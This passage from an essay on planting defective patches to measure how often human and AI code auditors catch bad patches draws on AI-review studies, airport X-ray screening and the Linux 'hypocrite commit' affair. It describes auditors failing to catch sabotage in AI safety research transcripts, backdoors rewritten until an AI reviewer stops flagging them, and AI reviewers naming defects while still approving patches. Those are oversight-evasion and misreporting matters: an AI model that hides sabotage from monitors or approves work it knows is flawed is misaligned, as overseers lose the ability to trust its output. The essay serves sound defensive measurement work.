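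AI help looked more promising for rechecking work that somebody had already accepted. OpenAI had CriticGPT look for problems in answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When it reported one, contractors agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, so the two figures don't show that people became four times as good at finding problems. But they suggest that an AI can help a company choose which accepted patches to recheck.

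### An experiment with and without ChatGPT's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested more directly how an AI review affects what people find. They recruited 29 professional developers who averaged 11 years' programming experience. The researchers wrote or adapted six small programs in both Java and Python, and injected 48 issues across the 12 versions.

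The experiment produced 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, developers had no AI help. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. In the third, they started from a complete list of the injected issues, which the researchers had written but presented as AI-generated.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
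| Issues reported per review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Confidence out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews contained an average of 42% of the injected issues, but developers who started from those reviews found no more of the injected issues than developers who started without one. They reported more issues in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two developers from outside the experiment rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the injected issues an average of 2.2 and ChatGPT's other findings an average of 1.6. The differences in time and confidence weren't statistically significant.

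If developers had kept all of ChatGPT's correct findings and searched the code as effectively as they did alone, they should have found more issues than they did. Suppose ChatGPT finds 42% of issues, a person finds 50%, and their misses are independent. Together they would miss 0.58 × 0.5 = 29% and find 71%.

This didn't happen, possibly because developers with ChatGPT's review looked mainly where the AI had pointed. They commented on about as many lines as developers without it, but different developers tended to choose the same lines. Tufano and colleagues warn that this could leave other parts of the code unexamined.

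The experiment was small, however. The study's statistical model gives a 95% interval of about half to about double for the effect of ChatGPT's review on the odds of finding an issue. A developer who finds 50% of issues alone might therefore find anywhere from 33% to 66% with ChatGPT. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the model treats results from the same developer as independent. AI help could have been quite useful or quite harmful without the experiment showing it.

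The 50% also isn't quite a catch rate for bad patches, because only about 14 of the 48 issues were functional defects, such as a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16. The others mostly concerned badly organised or documented code, which a reviewer might notice and still be right to accept the patch.

ChatGPT has improved a great deal since 2024, so its 42% is weak evidence about current AI reviewers. People's tendency to focus on the places a list flags may last longer. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites the experiment as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much.

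### A catch rate for a person, a tool and a procedure

Let *t* be the probability that the AI names a defect, *k* the probability that an auditor who sees it named rejects the patch because of it, and *u* the probability that the auditor catches a defect the AI didn't name. The catch rate with AI help is then

*p* = *tk* + (1 − *t*)*u*

A better AI raises *t*. But if its comments make auditors search less, *u* falls, and the net effect can go either way.

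Tufano and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of *u*, if we count finding an issue as rejecting a patch. With *t* at 42% and *p* at 50%, *u* is 14% if developers kept every correct comment. On average they kept 89% of ChatGPT's comments, and if they kept the correct ones at that rate, *u* is 22%. Both estimates are far below the 50% of issues that developers found alone. Less searching may not explain the whole gap, because the issues that ChatGPT missed may also have been hard for people to find.

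The table shows how different values of *u* would affect an auditor who catches 50% of defects alone, assuming *k* is 100%.

| Defects the AI names (*t*) | Catch rate if the auditor catches 50% of the rest | Catch rate if the auditor catches 14% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 91% |
| 80% | 90% | 83% |
| 42% | 71% | 50% |
| 0% | 50% | 14% |

With a very good AI, it hardly matters whether the auditor searches less, except in the bottom row. That row applies to any defects the AI never flags, however good it is at finding others. A backdoor may well be one of these, since an attacker can test it on a public AI reviewer and rewrite it until the AI no longer flags it. If AI help makes auditors search less, it could raise the average catch rate from 50% to 83% while reducing the catch rate for these backdoors from 50% to 14%.

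AI help can also reduce the value of a second auditor. Assume again that the developers who found 50% of issues with ChatGPT's review kept all of its correct findings. If two of them read the same AI review, both will find the same 42% of issues from it. If each independently finds 14% of the remainder, together they will find about 57%. Two people who each find 50% independently without AI would together find 75%.

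A catch rate therefore describes a person, a tool and a procedure together. It may change when the same auditors start using AI or switch to a newer AI reviewer. Planted defects can measure the combination directly, as long as auditors see the planted patches with the AI comments they would normally get.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people the AI's review only after they have finished their own, which should keep *u* close to the unassisted rate. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) makes a similar recommendation, based on a study in which ChatGPT reviewed code that people had already reviewed. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the issues that the people had raised, but about 40% of a sample of its additional comments were worth considering. Reading the AI's comments last takes extra time, and an auditor who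 expects a second chance may search less carefully the first time, so a company should test this arrangement too.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta of AI-written fixes for reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when the fixes were displayed, because reviewers felt responsible for checking them as well as the original patch. Meta then tried a version that collapsed the fixes in reviewers' view.

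In an eye-tracking experiment, 12 of 32 participants applied different criteria to code labelled as AI-written, according to *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026). Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logic errors and more quality problems. An auditor with that expectation might be especially likely to miss a logic error in an agent's patch.

People also did poorly in two other tests on deliberately flawed work. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 auditors with AI help and 90 minutes per audit fully identified 17% of the planted flaws. In a small pilot, 11 people with a minute and a half per program judged a median of 60% of programs correctly, where guessing would get about half right.

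### Naming the defect and rejecting the patch

In OpenAI's study and in Tufano's, reviewers succeeded if they pointed out the bug. An auditor also has to decide whether to accept the patch, and can point out a defect but accept the patch anyway. If auditors sometimes do this, the success rates from those studies overstate the catch rate.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured both steps, though only for AI reviewers. In November 2026 they gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 agent-written patches for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard benchmark's tests. Using stronger tests and a later recheck, the researchers classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering. The models could read the repository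 and run code but couldn't see the stronger tests.

The reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches and rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct ones, depending on the model and the effort. More effort helped; the strongest model, Opus, accepted 67% of wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. Some reviews at lower effort contained no visible reasoning, much like a human's approval without comment, and all of them accepted the patch.

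The researchers then examined what the reviews contained. With 55 wrong patches and nine combinations of model and effort, there were 495 reviews of wrong patches:

| | Named the defect | Named it in part | Did not name it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected the patch | 146 | 23 | 36 | 205 |
| Accepted the patch | 111 | 64 | 115 | 290 |
| Total | 257 | 87 | 151 | 495 |

In the same reviews, the reviewers named the defect 52% of the time and rejected the patch 41% of the time. They did both only 29% of the time, which is the catch rate. Counting partial descriptions of the defect would raise it to 34%.

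When an AI reviewer fully identified the defect, it rejected the patch only 57% of the time. If the AI's verdict is "pass" and the defect appears only in its comments, an auditor who reads just the verdict won't see it. The probability *k* could then be well below the 100% assumed in the table of AI-assisted catch rates.

For human auditors, too, a company should record separately whether each one named the planted defect and whether they rejected the patch. A single pass-or-fail score would not distinguish auditors who miss the defect from those who notice it and still approve the patch. The first group may need more time, better tools or different training, while the second may need clearer rules about which defects must stop a patch. If an auditor rejects the patch for an unrelated reason, somebody should check that reason, because the auditor may have found a defect that nobody planted.

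The figures for the Claude models warrant caution because AI models classified the content of the reviews and no person checked the classifications. Another reason for caution is that two of the three researchers work on an AI review tool, although the finding that no setting was a strong safeguard does not favor such products.

A more serious problem is that some of the "wrong" patches may have been acceptable. Each patch was supposed to solve a problem described in a GitHub issue, but the stronger tests sometimes checked behaviour that the issue didn't clearly ask for. An AI model judged that the issue required the tested behaviour for only six of the 55 wrong patches and didn't require it for 32. It judged most of the other 17 unclear. At high effort, Opus accepted one of the six, well below its overall rate of 45%, but with so few patches the 95% interval runs from 3% to 56%.

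So a reviewer that described a defect and still accepted the patch may sometimes have been right. The same ambiguity can arise when people review planted patches. Before the audits begin, a second engineer should confirm that each planted defect breaks a requirement the auditors know about and is serious enough to stop the patch. Otherwise an auditor who notices a defect but reasonably accepts the patch will be counted as having missed the defect.

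## Airport X-ray screening: test items planted in live work

Most of the reviewers in these experiments knew they were in a study, so they may not have read the code as they would at work. Live planting avoids this problem by mixing unmarked test items into people's ordinary work. Airports have done this for more than twenty years. Security screeners search X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs, which hardly ever appear, so software adds pictures of such items to some images, much as SAGE added artificial aircraft to radar screens. This is called threat image projection, and many countries require it, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger.

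Airport data show how many tests it takes to score one screener, and screening experiments show how much miss rates depend on how common the targets are.

### How threat image projection works

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe the procedure for cabin bags at a European airport. For about 3% of bags, the software takes an X-ray picture of a threat from a library of about 1,000 and places it at random in the image of the bag. Screeners know that such tests happen, but not when. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the software had added one. If it had, the picture disappears and the screener examines the real bag again. If it hadn't, staff search the bag or test it for traces of explosives. A message also appears when a screener misses a test picture.

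The software records each test as a hit or a miss, and the share of hits is the screener's hit rate. European rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

The system for cabin bags doesn't measure false alarms properly. If a screener presses the button when there is no test picture, the bag may be harmless, but it may also contain a real weapon or a bottle that breaks the rules on liquids. Checked baggage allows a better test because its screeners often work away from the passengers and can't compare the image with a real bag. The software can therefore show them a pre-recorded image of a whole bag, with or without a bomb, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags they flag. A team that plants defective patches can measure false alarms the same way if it also plants patches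 it has confirmed are sound.

Screeners differ in how readily they raise the alarm. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) studied 333 cabin-bag screeners in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. Some almost never raised the alarm when no test picture was shown, while one did so for 19% of bags. Hit rates may partly reflect this readiness, as in Edmundson's experiment.

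### How many tests a score needs

Hofer and Schwaninger checked whether screeners who scored well on even-numbered days also scored well on odd-numbered ones. For cabin bags, the correlation was only 0.19 after one month and 0.33 after seven. Comparing successive periods gave correlations of up to 0.58, still too low to judge individuals. Most screeners found nearly all the test pictures, so their scores differed little except by chance. For 74 screeners who viewed harder images of checked bags, the correlation between alternate days was 0.70 after one month and more than 0.9 after six.

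Unlike that study, which counted months, Buser and colleagues counted images, using 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, but they recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the person.

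| Reliability | Test images per screener (average) |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 481 |

The average screener saw 345 test images in six months. In most half-years, more than half of the screeners saw too few for a reliability of 0.9.

These numbers follow a formula that uses ρ, the correlation between results from the same person. With *n* tests per person,

reliability = *n*ρ / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

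The airport's figures imply a ρ of about 0.018, so its screeners had very similar hit rates. If their average were 85%, individual rates would have a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Auditors may differ much more. With a ρ of 0.1, a reliability of 0.7 takes 21 planted patches per auditor instead of 125. But reliability only measures how well a test distinguishes auditors from one another. After 21 plants, each auditor's catch rate would still be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

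Auditors also work far more slowly than screeners. If 3% of patches are plants and each audit takes fifteen minutes, an auditor needs 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work, to see 100 plants. A team of ten would see 100 in about two weeks. Live planting can therefore measure a team's average catch rate long before it can rank its members.

As the airport's average hit rate rose over time, screeners' scores became less informative, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had come to recognise the pictures, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of them a year. They advise replacing the easiest pictures when the hit rate approaches 90%. This makes sense for ranking screeners, but a company measuring its catch rate should be careful about copying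 it. If some real bad patches are easy to catch, removing the easy planted ones will make the auditors look worse than they are.

### Tests with real weapons

To check whether the scores reflected performance outside the software, Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of the items, a lower rate than for the projected pictures. Screeners with higher scores did better, and those one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of finding an item, which corresponds to finding roughly 85% of items rather than 79%.

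The scores therefore gave some indication of who was better at finding real items, but overstated how many they would find. One likely reason is that some pictures look artificial. In an earlier study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners judged about a third of the pictures unrealistic. The 79% is the catch rate for items that the airport's staff chose and hid, so it isn't the rate for real smugglers either. An earlier comparison by Mitroff and colleagues (2017) found a modest correlation between projection scores and covert test results in one set of data and none in another.

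Covert tests also expose screeners to threats that the software didn't add. Screeners who never meet such threats may assume that a bag is safe once a message tells them that there was no test picture. Auditors could make the same mistake by assuming that a patch is sound once they learn that it wasn't a plant.

### People miss more when targets are rare

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This rise in misses as targets become rarer is called the prevalence effect. In a 2007 follow-up with X-ray images of bags, Wolfe's group found miss rates of 20% when half of the bags contained a target and 46% when 2% did.

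Even rarer targets may be harder to find. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches in a bag-screening game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, so inattention may not explain the whole difference.

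Training doesn't remove the effect. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013), 125 new American screeners searched five sets of bags. Half of the bags in the fourth set contained a threat, while threats were rare in the other sets. The screeners did better on the fourth set and kept some of the improvement on the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Practice may have contributed, because the screeners had already searched three sets before the one with frequent threats.

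Other experiments found a smaller effect, or none. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people correct their last answer, and many did, because they had seen the target but pressed "no" out of habit. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that people still often missed some types of rare target even when they could correct themselves. An auditor who writes a review before accepting a patch is unlikely to make many errors out of habit, so the largest laboratory figures may exaggerate the problem for code.

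*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were consistently more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, and professionals were no less affected than novices. Larger studies found a smaller effect, perhaps because journals favoured striking results or because the larger studies used different tasks. The effect was stronger when people learned after every search whether they were right. When targets are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In recent experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells, the effect disappeared without feedback.

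This is mildly reassuring for patch audits, since auditors seldom get feedback on the patches they accept. But few of the experiments tested a prevalence below 1%, and bad patches may be much rarer than that.

### Stopping early or demanding more evidence

The rarity of targets could raise the miss rate by making people stop searching sooner or demand more evidence before reporting a target. Catches alone can't distinguish these explanations, but false alarms can help.

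Suppose an auditor takes a test in which half of the patches are bad, catches 80% of them and rejects 10% of the sound patches. In ordinary work, where bad patches are rare, the catch rate falls to 53%. If the auditor has started to stop two-thirds of the way through each patch, a third of the catches will disappear, along with about a third of the false alarms. If the auditor still reads everything but demands more evidence, false alarms will fall much further:

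| | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the patches are bad | 80% | 10% |
| Bad patches are rare, and the auditor stops early | 53% | 7% |
| Bad patches are rare, and the auditor demands more evidence | 53% | 2% |

The last row comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each patch arouses some amount of suspicion and that the auditor rejects it if the suspicion exceeds a threshold. If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for sound and bad patches, the first row implies that the two averages are 2.12 standard deviations apart and that the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the average for sound patches. Raising the threshold to 2.05 gives the last row. The auditor can still tell sound patches from bad ones equally well, but lets more bad ones through. These figures are only illustrative. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance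 in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) explains that in X-ray searches the spread seems to be larger for bags that contain threats.

An auditor may have good reason to demand more evidence before rejecting a patch. If one patch in 1,000 is bad, the auditor in the first row would reject about 125 sound patches for every bad one caught. With the higher threshold, the number falls to about 38. Colleagues who have to respond to the rejections would probably welcome the change, even though it lets more bad patches through.

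Both explanations have support. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) varied how often targets appeared in simulated bags. As targets became rarer, people demanded more evidence and said "no" sooner, but their ability to distinguish targets from harmless objects didn't change. When 98% of bags contained a target, false alarms rose. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports eye-tracking research suggesting that searchers also look at fewer objects when targets are rare. For moving images, however, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the extra misses to the evidence people demand rather than to stopping early.

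An auditor who stops searching early might do better with smaller patches, while one who demands too much evidence before rejecting a patch might need an easy way to ask for a second opinion instead.

### Whether planting makes people more alert

Most attempts to reduce the prevalence effect in the laboratory have failed. Making people wait before they answer didn't eliminate it, and neither did showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Of seven approaches that Wolfe's group tried in 2007, only short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback helped. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that these bursts also increased false alarms. The benefit lasted "at least for a while", according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*.

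Live planting spreads the extra targets through the work instead of presenting them in a burst. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this with volunteers who searched screens of similar shapes for a T or an O. In one experiment, 30 of 150 ordinary screens contained a target. The researchers then mixed in 50 test screens, 40 with one target and 10 with the other. On the ordinary screens, detection of the frequently planted target rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

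In another version, all the test screens contained the same target, and people became no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the target planted most often. A company that plants only missing permission checks may therefore raise its measured catch rate by making its auditors better at finding missing permission checks, without improving their detection of backdoors or other defects.

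The benefit didn't require feedback and seems to have come mainly from targets appearing more common. This also helps reconcile Becker's results with Caruso's. Feedback after every search reminds people that targets are rare, whereas feedback only after planted targets draws attention to the targets.

It isn't clear how much of this benefit would remain at the planting rates airports use. The test screens raised the share of screens with a target from 20% to 40%, whereas airports add pictures to 1% to 4% of bags. CREST's *What improves people's ability to detect rare targets* cautions that projected pictures may not yet look real enough to make threats seem more common. However, Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and others in which airports that adopted threat image projection detected more threats than airports that hadn't, though the airports may also have differed in other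 ways. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment in which inserted test cases improved detection no more than having a second person read every image.

### A rate that depends on the planting

None of these experiments used code. Searching an image takes seconds, while auditing a patch takes minutes and involves working out what the code does. Auditors also find plenty of ordinary faults, such as style problems, but these may not keep them watching for backdoors. Mitroff and Biggs's results suggest that people adjust to how often each kind of target appears.

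A company should therefore be wary of a test in which half the patches are bad. If the prevalence effect were as large for code as it was in the 2005 experiment, auditors who caught 93% of bad patches in such a test would catch only 70% when 1% of patches were bad. They might catch an even smaller share if only one patch in 1,000 were bad. The effect may have been smaller in the security experiments, where each participant saw only one change and had little chance to learn how common vulnerabilities were.

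Live planting comes closer to ordinary conditions, but it also changes them by making bad patches more common. Suppose one real patch in 1,000 is bad and a company uses planted bad patches in 3% of all audits. Then 1,000 audits will include 30 plants and about one real bad patch, so auditors will see bad patches about 31 times as often as they would without planting. If this makes them more alert, they will also catch more of the real ones. The measured catch rate will then apply to real bad patches while planting continues, provided that the plants resemble them. If the company stops planting, the catch rate may fall, and the company will have no plants with which to measure the drop.

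The company could estimate this effect by planting defects at different rates in different periods and comparing the catch rates. But it would need about 350 plants in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60%. A period in which plants made up 1% of audits would then take about 35,000 audits, or nearly 9,000 hours at fifteen minutes each. Most companies will find it cheaper to keep planting at a steady rate and use the catch rate measured under those conditions.

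## The Linux kernel in 2021: flawed patches sent without consent

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, tested maintainers of the Linux kernel without their knowledge. The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone. Anyone can propose a change to the kernel by emailing a patch to a public mailing list, and the maintainer responsible for that part of the code decides whether to merge it.

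### Five patches under false names

Wu and Lu wanted to show that an attacker could get a vulnerability into the kernel through a small, innocent-looking patch, which they called a "hypocrite commit". The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021) lists five patches that they sent under two invented names, although the kernel's rules forbid this:

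| Sent | Patch | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | Genuine but incomplete fix, sent under a false name by accident | Ignored |
| 9 August | Flawed | Rejected; first reply after 7 hours |
| 20 August | Valid, though meant to be flawed | Accepted |
| 20 August | Flawed | Reviewer spotted the error and suggested corrections; first reply after 4½ hours |
| 21 August | Flawed | Maintainer found the error; first reply after 6 days |

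The accepted patch was valid only because Wu and Lu had misunderstood how part of the kernel works. Their paper still described the patch as incorrect.

### The ban and the search for other bad patches

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted the paper in November 2020 after its reviewers rated it among the top 5% of submissions. In a statement the following May, IEEE S&P (2021) admitted that one reviewer had briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, which nobody followed up.

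People outside the conference objected as soon as Wu and Lu tweeted the paper's abstract. The conference asked the authors to consult their university's ethics board. The board ruled that the study was not research on human subjects, and the paper stayed in the programme. The conference later found that the board had received too little detail about the experiment.

In April 2021, the same research group began sending new, poor-quality patches to the kernel. The university maintains that the group sent them in good faith, but many developers suspected another experiment. On 20 April Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's leading maintainers, asked other maintainers to reject everything from the university. The next day the heads of the university's computer science department, Heimdahl and Terveen (2021), announced in *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* that they had suspended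 the research.

The Linux Foundation then demanded the information needed to identify every deliberately flawed patch from any of the university's experiments, according to *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* (Tom's Hardware). The foundation also asked the researchers to withdraw the paper, which they did on 26 April, before the conference could vote on retracting it.

Meanwhile, kernel developers rechecked 435 commits (merged patches) connected with the university. More than 80 developers helped, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix*. They judged 349 of the commits correct and 39 in need of fixing. Other developers had already fixed or reverted 25, and one more commit's author had asked for its removal. Another 12 no longer mattered because the code they changed no longer existed, and nine were much older than the research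 group.

Rechecking 435 commits at fifteen minutes each would take 109 hours. Only one of those commits came from the experiment. It was the valid patch, which the developers removed because it was submitted under a false name.

The recheck revealed more about missed defects than the experiment did. Maintainers had merged 64 incorrect patches from people who were apparently trying to help, excluding the valid patch that the board counted among the 39. Some of the errors may not have been serious enough to stop a patch, but at least some of the 64 were misses. We can't calculate a catch rate from them because nobody counted the group's bad patches that maintainers had rejected. The rate would be 50% if maintainers had rejected another 64, but 20% if they had rejected only 16.

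### The researchers' defence

In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) said they wanted to improve how open-source projects review patches and never meant flawed code to reach users. They planned to wait until a maintainer approved a patch by email, then immediately point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to merge the patch and supply a correct one. To save maintainers' time, they kept each flawed patch to fewer than five changed lines. They also chose real bugs to fix, so that the kernel would gain something.

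The University of Minnesota researchers wrote in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that they did not ask permission because maintainers "would be on the lookout" for the patches. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to measure how carefully people review on an ordinary day.

No flawed patch from the experiment entered the kernel, so the main claim in Wu and Lu's defence is true. But the experiment did not go as planned. In the advisory board's account, developers found the errors themselves, and Wu and Lu ignored one reviewer's suggested corrections instead of sending a better patch. A maintainer also merged the valid patch while they apparently believed it was flawed. They asked about it after the maintainer had accepted it, but the maintainer told them it was fine. If they had been right, the flaw might have reached the kernel.

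### The objections

The maintainers had not agreed to take part. In Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021), Kroah-Hartman says he was unhappy to learn only "after the fact" that he had been "researched on". The conference concluded that the study had violated people's autonomy, whether or not it counted as research on human subjects, and criticised the researchers for deceiving participants without debriefing them.

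The study also wasted reviewers' time, as Wu and Lu admitted. One maintainer tried to teach an apparent beginner how to correct a patch that the supposed beginner already knew was bad. The advisory board describes reviewers' time as the community's scarcest resource and says this episode caused much of the bad feeling.

The loss of trust was the most damaging consequence. In December 2020, Linderud, Torres-Arias and two colleagues warned in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication* that the affair could damage relations between academics and open-source developers. They also feared that the experiment had put exploitable code into the kernel and that automated tools might copy it into other versions. The fear was unfounded, but outsiders could not check because nothing identified the flawed patches. Four months later, the same uncertainty led developers to recheck hundreds of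 honest contributions.

By May 2021 the University of Minnesota had accepted most of this. Its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) called the study "ill-conceived" and confirmed that it had involved only four patches, one of them valid. Michael Oakes, the university's incoming interim head of research, agreed that the researchers should have asked permission, but thought that the department should oversee such experiments rather than the ethics board. The conference instead created its own ethics committee, which can reject papers that a university's board has approved.

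### Why the experiment could not measure a catch rate

Three flawed patches would have been too few to measure the catch rate well, even with every maintainer's consent. Even if all three rejections were catches, the result rules out very little, because reviewers who catch only 37% of bad patches would catch three in a row 5% of the time.

The rejections may not all have been catches, either. The advisory board believes that review worked as intended, but the conference found that developers rejected the patches for various reasons, not necessarily because of the bugs. If none of the three was a catch, the catch rate could still be as high as 63%. The experiment is compatible with any catch rate, depending on how one scores the rejections.

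The patches were also poor tests. One copied an earlier bad submission, which a maintainer might have remembered. While reviewing it, developers realised that the sender's name was false, so they later ignored the sender's genuine fix. The flawed patch of 21 August also came from this sender, and its reviewer may have been unusually suspicious as a result.

Wu and Lu described the experiment as a demonstration rather than a measurement. One flawed patch that passed review would have shown that the attack was possible, but the conference found no convincing evidence even for that.

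### Planting with permission

The conference thought a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative and much less risky. That is probably right for a demonstration, but participants in a simulated project know they are in a study. A company can plant defects in its own auditors' real work without repeating what happened in Minnesota, though each precaution makes the test a little less like ordinary auditing.

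Before planting anything, the company should ask its auditors to consent to having plants among the patches they review over, say, the next year. It should explain how it will use the results, but not announce individual tests. Auditors would then not be unwitting subjects, and the researchers' difficulty about asking permission would be largely resolved. Auditors who expect a test in a particular week may be extra alert that week, but they can't easily stay that way through a year of mostly real patches.

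A manager's approval does not replace approval from the auditors themselves. In their withdrawal letter, Wu and Lu (2021) wrote that researchers should get approval from a community's leaders beforehand. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* go further and require the explicit agreement of the individual developers involved.

Asking for consent makes the test somewhat less realistic because people who expect tests may search harder, as in airport screening. The measurement also excludes auditors who refuse. If eight of ten auditors agree and catch 60% of the planted patches, while the two who refuse would have caught 30%, the team's true average is 54%. The company should also account for the auditors' time, since 30 planted patches among 1,000 audits take seven and a half hours at fifteen minutes each.

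The company also needs to keep a register of plants and record each one before it goes out. Each entry should contain the exact patch, the location of the defect, the reason the defect should block the patch, and a correct fix. A second engineer should confirm all of this, since Wu and Lu were wrong about one of their own patches. If the company ends the programme, it can then remove every plant in minutes, without rechecking 435 commits as the kernel developers did.

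Only two or three people should be able to read the register, and nobody should be able to change an old entry unnoticed. The company can make changes detectable by giving an outsider a cryptographic hash of each new entry. The hash is a short code calculated from the entry's text, and it no longer matches if anyone alters that text. A planter then can't secretly delete an embarrassing miss or decide afterwards that a patch rejected for some other reason counts as a catch.

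Whoever checks the planted defects can't also audit them, because the defects must be kept secret from the auditors. In a team of four, this excludes a quarter of the people whose catch rate the company wants to know. Requiring two engineers to agree on every defect also favours clear-cut defects, whereas real patches often contain debatable ones, so the measured catch rate may be too high.

Wu and Lu relied on an email to stop a maintainer from merging a flawed patch. An email can arrive late, and the maintainer can disagree with it. A company can instead have its merging software check every approved patch against the register of planted defects. If the patch is listed, the software records that the auditor missed it and refuses to merge it. If the check fails to run properly, nothing merges. The software should also keep planted patches out of test systems and away from other coding agents,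 which might otherwise copy the defect into new patches that the register doesn't list.

However, auditors will notice if an approved patch never appears in the product. The company also cannot easily plant a defect in an urgent repair or in a change that colleagues are waiting to build on. Most planted defects will therefore be in isolated changes that are not urgent, and auditors may read those more carefully than urgent patches.

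Once an auditor has accepted or rejected a plant, the company should tell them it was planted and explain the defect. Otherwise the auditor may put more work into it, like the maintainer who patiently coached a beginner who didn't exist, and colleagues may investigate why an agent wrote such a strange patch. But auditors will learn what plants look like and tell each other, so the company can rarely reuse one. If it needs about 90 plants to estimate the catch rate reasonably precisely, it may have to write about 90. The company could wait until the end of each week to tell auditors, so that several could see the same plant, but any time they spent on it in the meantime would be wasted.

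Finally, the results should not affect anyone's pay, promotion or job. Auditors can hardly refuse consent freely if their manager will see who refused. Those who fear a bad score also have a reason to share tips about planted defects or reject any patch that looks doubtful. Few companies could test each auditor enough times to score individuals fairly.

The company can enforce this separation by storing auditors' names apart from the register and giving managers only the team's average. This also makes it easier to disclose the planted defects. When the Linux community asked to see the flawed patches, the researchers at first withheld them because the email threads would have identified the people who had replied.

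Keeping test scores out of auditors' appraisals could make the test less realistic if the company normally holds them responsible for defects they let through. But auditors who can't tell a planted patch from a real one have the same reason to read both carefully.

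## When a rate measured on planted defects holds for real ones

A catch rate measured on planted defects applies to real ones if both are equally easy to find on average and auditors work the same way on both. The tests of people described so far varied widely in how well they met these conditions, and their catch rates range from 3% to 93%.

| Test | Source of the defects | Share of items that were bad | What reviewers were told | Time per item | Catch rate |
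|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues, 2021: Java change | Written by researchers | All | Study of code review | One online session | 65% (SQL injection), 21% (unchecked quantity) |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022: Java change | Written by researchers | All | Nothing special | One online session | 3% (logged password), 21% (MD5) |
| The same change | Written by researchers | All | Focus on security | One online session | 46% (logged password), 62% (MD5) |
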